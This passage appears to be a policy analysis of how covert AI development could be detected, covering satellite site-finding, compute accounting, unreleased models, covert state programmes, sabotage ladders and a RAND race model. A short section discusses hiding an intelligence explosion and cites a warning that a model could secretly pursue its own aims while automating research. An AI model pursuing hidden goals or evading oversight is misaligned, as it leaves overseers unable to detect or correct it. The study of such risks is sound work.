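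Epoch AI usually learns of a site from the news, a company announcement or an existing database, then uses images to confirm it. For example, after a New York Times report alerted them to new Amazon data centres in Mississippi, its researchers searched the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

When Epoch AI's database launched in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten still use the 15% figure, but on 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

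Outsiders have yet to locate around half of the world's AI computing power. Most of it is probably not secret, since Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent and mostly American sites and has yet to examine many smaller ones. But with so much still to locate, outsiders cannot find a covert site by elimination. Intelligence agencies, which have better images and can intercept communications, could presumably do better, though nobody outside them knows by how much.

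### People who might talk

Frontier programmes also need staff. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide do work relevant to frontier development. That is few enough that an intelligence agency could notice if many of them vanished from public life. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and inferred that they were working on an atomic bomb.

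Insiders may also come forward. Scher suggests paying them, as the American securities regulator does. It gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also proposes asylum for informants and their families. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes among the easiest measures to set up, but warn that their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A covert project that can hand more of its work to AI agents needs fewer people, so it is less likely to be exposed by an insider.

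People may be the only source of evidence about small-scale research. Scher cites a study which found that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to make about half of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a covert programme aiming at the frontier would eventually need a cluster big enough to attract attention.

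### Whether a hidden site could do the reference run

The reference cluster of 146,000 H100s has an IT power of about 212 MW, more than 20 times Clymer's 10 MW. An observer would be very unlikely to miss it if its owner made no effort to hide it.

It is much less clear whether a deliberately hidden cluster would be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000, a range they consider very uncertain. A cluster of 100,000 could finish the reference run in 146 days, and one of about 53,000 could do it in nine months, the longest that is usually worthwhile. A state that could obtain the chips and wait several months might therefore repeat the largest known run of 2025 in secret.

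It gets easier with time. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer will need only about 16,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days to reach the same capability two years later. Whether that is above or below 10 MW depends on the chips:

| Chips | IT power for 16,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| H100 | 23 MW |
| GB200 | 13 MW |
| At the efficiency projected for Google's Omaha site in 2028 | 7 MW |

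The last row uses Epoch AI's projection that Omaha will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW of IT power by the third quarter of 2028. Heat and power use can reveal a site, so each new, more efficient generation of chips lets an owner fit more computing into a building without attracting notice. Export controls limit this gain, because the newest chips are the hardest for a restricted buyer to get.

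Concealment suits an actor that wants to reach a fixed level of capability much better than one that wants to keep up with the frontier or lead it. If the largest training runs need 3.6 million H100-equivalents in two years, a hidden cluster of 100,000 would have less than 3% of that.

An agreement to limit AI development would be harder to monitor than these figures suggest, because some proposals set very low limits. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, an amount of computation that about 290 H100s could perform in 100 days, and would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Satellites could not detect violations that small, so inspectors would have to rely on chip records and informants.

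### Known sites with a hidden purpose

Someone who knows where a cluster is may still not know who uses it. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as "speculative". Cloud companies rent capacity to developers under contracts that are often secret, and a government could be a customer.

If the owner cooperates, an inspector could check how its chips are used through a method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of all the work its chips do, and the inspector checks the register, for instance by rerunning a sample of the work on a separate cluster that both sides trust. The inspector then subtracts the verified chip-hours from the total available, and the owner passes if too few remain for a prohibited training run.

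Ruling out a covert training run gets harder as fleets grow, because the run takes a smaller share of the fleet's capacity. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 provide about 15 billion chip-hours a year, and the reference run takes 350 million, or 2.3% of that. An inspector would have to account for almost 98% of the fleet's work to rule out one such run. A run with 16,000 H100-equivalents would take only 0.25%, which is probably less than the error in any practical accounting system.

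It may be easier to restrict what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart describe limiting connections so that chips can exchange data quickly within groups of, for example, 128, but only slowly between groups. The slow connections could carry answers to customers, which are small amounts of text, but not the gradients in a large training run. This should need only minor changes to existing equipment, plus inspectors on site to make sure nobody adds cables. It would be less useful against reinforcement learning, because most of the chips there generate text.

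Measuring power use from outside the chips would be less intrusive, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it could reliably tell training from other work if a well-resourced state wanted to disguise the training. Most of the methods they describe still need years of development.

### Unreleased models

Some secrecy about results is normal in the industry. A company tests and adjusts a new model for weeks or months before release, and its staff often use it in the meantime. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that in 2025 OpenAI also had a model that performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but planned to hold it back for months.

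The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The institute, an advocacy group that supports the Trump administration, does not explain how it reached that estimate. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* also uses a figure of two months when discussing how much more insiders know than outsiders. It warns that two months would contain far more progress if AI research accelerated. At five times the speed, the same delay would hide ten months of progress at the old pace.

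A two-month gap is small compared with the average seven-month lag between Chinese and American models. It matters more to a government that wants warning of a dangerous capability, such as the ability to find unpatched software flaws.

Outsiders can learn a good deal about what goes into a model by estimating a company's chips and power, reading its accounts if it is listed, and seeing whom it hires. They cannot tell from this how well an unreleased model performs, and even their estimates of the inputs are rough. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 was 940,000 H100-equivalents wide, which is enough computing power for six reference clusters.

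American rules leave much of this gap open. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, lets the government test powerful models for up to 30 days before a company gives them to trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary and, as the America First Policy Institute reads it, covers only models that a company plans to release. The export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic that month covered two named models but, judging by a leaked text, not their successors. The government knows even less about Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, because it has never released a model. The institute suggests requiring companies to disclose any model that matches or beats their best, or to report regularly on their internal models and the computing power they devote to them.

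#### Whether a decisive advance could stay secret

The blog post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a company could conceal an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every important field. A company might want to hide this from competitors, foreign spies, or a government that could shut it down or take it over. The post describes such secrecy as somewhat unlikely but plausible, and says that it may not meet readers' standards of rigour.

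Covert AI development could be hard to detect. A developer would not have to hide its data centres, because the same buildings can serve customers or run AI systems that do research. Few employees would have to know about the project, because AI systems would do most of the work, and a company can monitor those systems completely and erase their memories. An employee who spoke out might sound like one more person exaggerating what AI can do. According to one commenter, a whistleblower would need proof, such as records of the model at work.

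The funding objection has weakened most since the post appeared. The author guessed that an intelligence explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion. He was unsure whether a company could raise that much privately without revealing its best models, but leaned towards thinking it could, citing other privately funded megaprojects and the $40 billion that OpenAI had raised. Anthropic's cash and the proceeds of its share offering now exceed that range. But as a listed company it must also inform shareholders, and it owes its suppliers far more money than it has, so it could not easily stop serving customers to free up chips.

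The argument about staff is weaker for now, because people still supervised the work that Claude "led" at Anthropic in August 2026, and hundreds of them would notice a sudden acceleration. It will strengthen if companies need fewer people to direct their research. The company itself might also not fully understand what it had. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a developer could unknowingly automate its research with a model that secretly pursues its own aims, with no outsider in a position to notice.

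Another commenter on the post points out that the problem would be far easier if only one or two companies could make such an advance, because governments could place inspectors inside those companies instead of searching the world for hidden clusters.

### Evidence of covert state programmes

Chip smuggling is the best-documented covert activity in AI, but it is stronger evidence of hidden purchases than of hidden programmes. Many of the chips smuggled into China passed through commercial vendors, and some may have been used to train models that Chinese companies then published. A state agency could also have bought some of them. Estimates of smuggling can't rule this out, because they are estimates of the number of chips and include little information about who ended up with them.

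Claims about particular secret sites can rest on weak evidence. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* speculates that a vast military complex under construction in south-west Beijing could conceal a data centre for developing AGI. Citing the Financial Times, it describes a site of about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, with signs of underground building. The ordinary explanation is a military command centre, which one would also expect to be large and tightly guarded, with tunnels. These features would make it possible to hide a data centre there, but they are not evidence of one.

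Better evidence would be a power supply or cooling plant much larger than a command centre needs, large deliveries of accelerators, or the transfer of experienced AI researchers to the site. Even an underground cluster has to get rid of its heat. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling machinery can help confirm a suspicion about an underground site, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that the sensors have to be close to the site, so they are no use for a general search.

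China has enough chips for a secret programme in principle. A reference cluster of 146,000 H100-equivalents would take about 8% of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are in the country. But Chinese developers already complain of shortages, so diverting that many chips to a state programme would probably cause delays that people in the industry would notice, even if they did not know the reason.

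The lack of public reports of covert programmes is only weak evidence that none exist. Outsiders cannot rule out a well-hidden cluster of tens of thousands of chips, and an intelligence agency that found one might keep the discovery secret to protect its sources. Similarly, the extent of Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme became clear only after inspectors could enter the country.

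## What decides which route is open

Iraq hid its enrichment programme because it was vulnerable to another Israeli attack and had no great power to protect it. Narang's theory explains such choices through a short series of conditions. A different series helps explain who builds AI capacity openly, who looks for a patron and who waits.

### Narang's conditions

*Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022) sets out the sequence of conditions from Narang's book. A state without an acute security threat becomes a technical hedger. A threatened state with a formal guarantee from a great power becomes an insurance hedger, like Japan. A threatened state without a guarantee becomes a hard hedger, like Sweden, if its leaders do not agree that it should have the bomb.

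A state whose leaders do agree will sprint if it is too strong for others to stop by force or economic pressure. If others could stop it, it takes the sheltered route when a major power finds it useful enough to overlook the programme. Otherwise, it has to hide the programme.

NDU Press's review reports that ten states have tried to build nuclear weapons in secret and only South Africa succeeded. All three states sheltered by a patron (Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) succeeded. Three cases are very few, and a state whose patron lost patience early might not have been counted as sheltered, but the difference is still large.

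The same review criticises the theory on several points. States usually want the bomb because they feel threatened, so beginning with threats is partly circular. Narang also has no general account of how leaders come to agree. And a state's trust in its protector matters more than whether a treaty has been signed. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, by Monteiro and Debs, avoids this last problem because in its theory a state is willing to seek the bomb only if it faces a grave threat and no ally offers reliable protection.

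### Five questions for AI

Like the AI versions of the four strategies, the questions below are an original adaptation, and nobody has tested them.

| Question, in order | Nearest condition in Narang | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the actor need to train at the frontier, or will access do? | Threat and guarantee | If access will do, it buys access and may keep a reserve |
| Can it openly get enough chips and power? | None | If not, it needs a patron, secret purchases or patience |
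| Has it the people? | None | If not, its chips are at best a reserve |
| Can anyone stop it? | Vulnerability to prevention | If not, it can build openly at full speed |
| Will a patron help? | Shelter by a major power | If not, a vulnerable actor must hide or wait |

Narang's sequence does not measure how close a state is to having a bomb, which Shaw considers one of its strengths. An AI version must include inputs, because the number of chips needed for a frontier training run immediately rules out most countries, and that number grows every year.

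The table has no separate row for agreement among leaders. At a company with a controlling founder, one person can decide. In a government, agreement is part of the first question, because ministers who disagree about whether access is good enough are unlikely to pay for a cluster.

Whether an actor can get chips and whether others will stop it are questions that overlap more than the corresponding questions would for a nuclear program. For most actors outside the United States and China, the same licensing office in Washington largely determines both answers.

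### Six actors

| Actor | Needs frontier training? | Chips and power, openly? | People? | Who could stop it? | Patron? | Route indicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firm with its own capital | Yes | Yes | Yes | Washington | Not needed | Rapid independent development |
| New laboratory | Yes | Rented | Often | Its suppliers | Cloud and chip companies | Patron-supported |
| China | Yes | Too few chips | Yes | The US can slow it | None | Independent development, with some secret purchases |
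| UAE | Perhaps | Under US licence | Few | The US, or Iran by force | The US | Patron-supported |
| UK | Not at present | Too few chips, costly power | Some, many in American firms | The US, by refusing chips | Possibly the US | Capacity in reserve |
| North Korea | Doubtful | No | Few | Chip suppliers | None with chips to spare | Small covert programme using open-weight models |

Google and Meta fit their row well, but Microsoft does not. It had the money and the data centres but relied for years on OpenAI's models. Its right to use the models themselves was good enough for its products, so even a very rich firm may answer "no" to the first question.

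OpenAI and Anthropic took the route expected of a new laboratory, but xAI, which had a very rich owner, started building its own cluster 14 months after its founding. A laboratory's capital therefore predicts its route better than its age does.

China's developers roughly fit the table, but Beijing's treatment of American chips does not. Beijing kept most of the H200s that Washington approved out of the mainland, even though letting them in would have helped China catch up faster, apparently because it would rather be short of chips now than depend on an American supplier later. The row also describes China as one actor, although some of its companies rent chips abroad, others wait for Huawei's, and some probably use smuggled ones.

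The UAE has found a patron, but so far it has mostly gained hosting. Britain's public chips would take seven years to complete the reference run, so Britain is closer to having plain access than a useful reserve. Relying on access is reasonable only if Britain can trust its suppliers. The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 showed that a decision in Washington can deprive customers in allied countries of a leading model.

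North Korea's nuclear programme is a poor guide to whether it can train frontier AI models. China tolerated its nuclear weapons, but training a frontier model would require a supply of accelerators, and China has too few for its own developers. There is no public evidence of a North Korean frontier programme. Anthropic reported in 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies under false identities. Such purposes require only access to an existing model, even if that access is obtained by deception.

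### Whether rivals would sabotage a programme

The US government already stops or slows other countries' AI programmes by refusing them chips. It is harder to say whether anyone could stop the United States or China, because neither needs the other's permission to build.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals could and would disable a state's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now runs Meta's AI work. They argue that a state that built superintelligence could dominate the others if it kept control of it, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Rivals would have reason to disable the project in either case, and since they could do so fairly easily, the state should expect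 an attack before it finishes. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

They describe a ladder of possible actions:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and learn what to target.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt data, weights or chips so that the trained model disappoints. Training runs often go wrong anyway, which provides cover.
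3. Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or power plants.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy data centres.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think fortifying data centres would fail. No current defence protects a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would also make adding chips later very hard, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. The delay alone nearly rules out burial. The fastest American sites reach 1 GW in about a year, so a buried one would take at least three years, and on the present trend frontier training runs would grow 125-fold in that time.

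#### Three ways to avert an attack

Karl Mueller, in RAND's collection of papers, considers the same danger from the perspective of the state that might be attacked and groups its options into three approaches.

A state can *protect and preempt*. It can shoot down missiles, conceal or harden its sites, or spread the work so that no single loss would stop it. It must pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker can still target whatever remains unprotected. The state could also disable the attacker's weapons first, at the risk of starting the war it meant to avoid.

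A state can threaten to retaliate against an attack, and respond if one happens. Nuclear weapons and strong conventional forces make a large open attack on American or Chinese data centres very dangerous. They do much less to deter a small attack that the victim can't trace. Retaliating only against the attacker's own AI projects may not deter an attack, since a state that is losing the race might gladly accept equal damage on both sides.

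A state can also *reassure and reward*, for example by sharing technology, opening its projects to inspection or deliberately leaving its data centres vulnerable. Such offers work best when the benefits last only as long as the other side behaves. But a state cannot protect its data centres as fully as possible and also leave them vulnerable enough to reassure others. Mueller prefers measures such as better ways of tracing attacks and more resilient infrastructure, which interfere least with the other approaches.

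In their AGI Rideout proposal of April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller call for resilience and want the United States to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The plan aims to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes and to leave American leaders with as many choices as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, because a project that nobody can disable would remove the deterrent. They also want states to place large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

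#### Objections to the sabotage argument

The political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter for RAND that AGI is very unlikely to let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or block every missile. Nobody could test such a plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random and keep key systems off any network. If nuclear deterrence survives, coming second in the race to AGI is bad for a state but does not threaten its existence, and a preventive attack makes much less sense.

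Fearon may well be right about the weapons, but leaders act on what they believe. Mueller stresses that fear of a decisive weapon could alone provoke an attack, and he advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do. He admits that the American government has little control over this, because companies have a strong incentive to make large claims to investors.

Mueller also doubts that China would want to attack. China might let American companies do the expensive pioneering and plan to make better use of the results. It would then spy on American laboratories, and crippling them would set back its own plan.

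A state would also have difficulty knowing what to attack and when, because outsiders often can't tell whether a site is training a model or serving customers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary services, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was complying, an idea they call speculative. Without inspections, a state could strike a harmless site or miss the training run it feared.

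The safest attacks for a state to make are also the least likely to work for long. Corrupting a training run delays the victim by some weeks and wastes money. Crippling the whole American industry would mean hitting many sites owned by several companies, and developers can keep copies of their weights elsewhere. An attack on that scale would be an obvious act of war against a nuclear power.

In early 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MAIM already described relations between the AI superpowers. Since then, American companies have built gigawatt sites above ground and in full view, and no publicly known attack has tried to stop a frontier run. Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres were part of a wider war. Perhaps no project has yet alarmed a rival enough to provoke an attack, or covert sabotage has passed for ordinary technical failure. But deterrence should make developers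 hold back for fear of sabotage, and none seem to be doing so. Until that changes, resilience looks like the safer policy, especially since companies already gain some by spreading their work over many sites.

### Secrecy, patrons or speed

Refusal of chips and physical attack put different pressures on an actor.

An actor that cannot get a licence for chips can buy them secretly, find a patron that will obtain permission, or make its own. Gulf states found a patron, while China has done a good deal of both secret buying and domestic production. Moving quickly helps little once a supplier refuses to sell, but buyers have a reason to stock up before a new rule takes effect.

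The threat of attack is in principle a stronger reason for secrecy, but a frontier cluster is hard to hide. A state that fears attack would do better to conceal what a known cluster is doing, or to spread the work over several sites, as Emirati officials reportedly plan to do with most of their campus.

A patron can attract attackers as well as deter them, as Iran's threat against Stargate UAE suggests. Iran might have been less interested in an Emirati project without American partners, but such a project would not have had the chips.

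Moving faster gives a rival less time to act. Two contributors to RAND's collection disagree about whether speed makes the world safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is a long approach to AGI in which nobody knows how far others have got, so a faster and more open race could reduce miscalculation. Miles Brundage argues that racing makes developers cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, but a state that feared sabotage would have good reason to race quickly and in secret, which neither contributor recommends.

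### How actors change route

In his original article, Narang tried to explain why a state chooses a strategy *at a given time*, and tested his theory on India. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but did not commit to building usable weapons until the late 1980s. AI developers change routes much faster, usually because the answer to one of the five questions has changed.

| Actor | What changed | Change of route |
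|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More suppliers became available | From one main patron to several |
| Microsoft | Its contract let it pursue AGI alone | From patron only to patron and competitor |
| G42 | Washington offered chips in return for a break with China | From Chinese equipment to an American patron |
| South Korea | Officials saw the gap with the frontier widen | From a reserve towards a frontier programme |

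None of the four turned to secrecy. This may only reflect which cases are known, since successful concealment leaves no public record, but each also had a better option.

Allison and Herzog note that, in the nuclear case, tools that help a state to hide improve fairly steadily because commercial demand drives them, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a scandal. For example, inspectors gained wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's programme, and investigators began combining trade and shipping data after the exposure of the Khan network. A sudden improvement can catch a state partway through a hidden programme, forcing it to pause, retreat or sprint.

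The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips could have a similar effect on Chinese companies that rent capacity in Southeast Asia. Companies that lose this capacity can wait for Huawei chips, rent inside the United States while that remains legal, or buy smuggled chips. Smuggling will be most tempting to companies that have already planned large training runs, so it may well increase in 2027 even if the rule works as intended.

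### RAND's model of the race

The five questions concern how an actor can build. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) instead model whether a country that can already compete should hurry.

In the basic model, two identical countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, below one half. Any acceleration reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, which represents disasters such as loss of control, misuse or war.

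A country whose rival stays at the baseline gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the value of winning. If the rival has already accelerated, *c* is unavoidable, so accelerating too is always the better choice.

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the left side is 16, and the result depends on whether the expected loss from disaster is more or less than 16.

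| Choices | Payoffs if *c* = 10 | Payoffs if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for it, 34 for the other | 46 for it, 14 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

With the lower cost, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 when they could have had 60, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. With the higher cost, neither wants to accelerate alone, so mutual restraint is stable. A race is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even countries that agree about the danger need ways to verify each other's restraint.

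A second version lets the race continue over many rounds. AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *p*, and the countries meanwhile earn returns from ordinary progress. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

Here *C* is a country's payoff per round when both are cautious, and *F* is its payoff when it accelerates alone. In the example with *c* = 10, the payoff per round from caution has to exceed that from acceleration by at least 0.67 if *p* is 0.9, and by at least 6 if *p* is 0.5. So restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

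At present, though, caution is probably less profitable than speed, as the rapid growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue suggests. If *F* is larger than *C*, restraint in this version requires the loss from a disaster to be well above the gain from winning. Restraint is easier to sustain in the model when countries can respond to each other's past behaviour. If each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, and AGI is still far off, they can keep holding back as long as both do better under joint caution than in a joint race.

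The model also assumes that governments set the pace and that both countries judge the benefits and risks alike. The first assumption fits the United States poorly, since its companies make most of the decisions. The model covers only countries that can train at the frontier under their own control, which leaves out four of the six actors in the table above.

This helps locate the disagreement about sabotage. If Fearon is right, *A* − *B* is smaller than many leaders think, and they give up less by holding back. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a rival can use sabotage to cancel the advantage of accelerating. In the example, if sabotage cut a lone accelerator's chance of winning from 70% back to 50%, the accelerator would end up with 50 instead of 66 and would do better to stay at the baseline.

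Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result could change if following were more profitable than leading (*B* above *A*), in which case neither country would accelerate. Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind the frontier while using less computing power than the leaders, so *B* may already be close to *A* for ordinary commercial purposes. Whether the same is true of AGI depends on how much a leader could do in those seven months.
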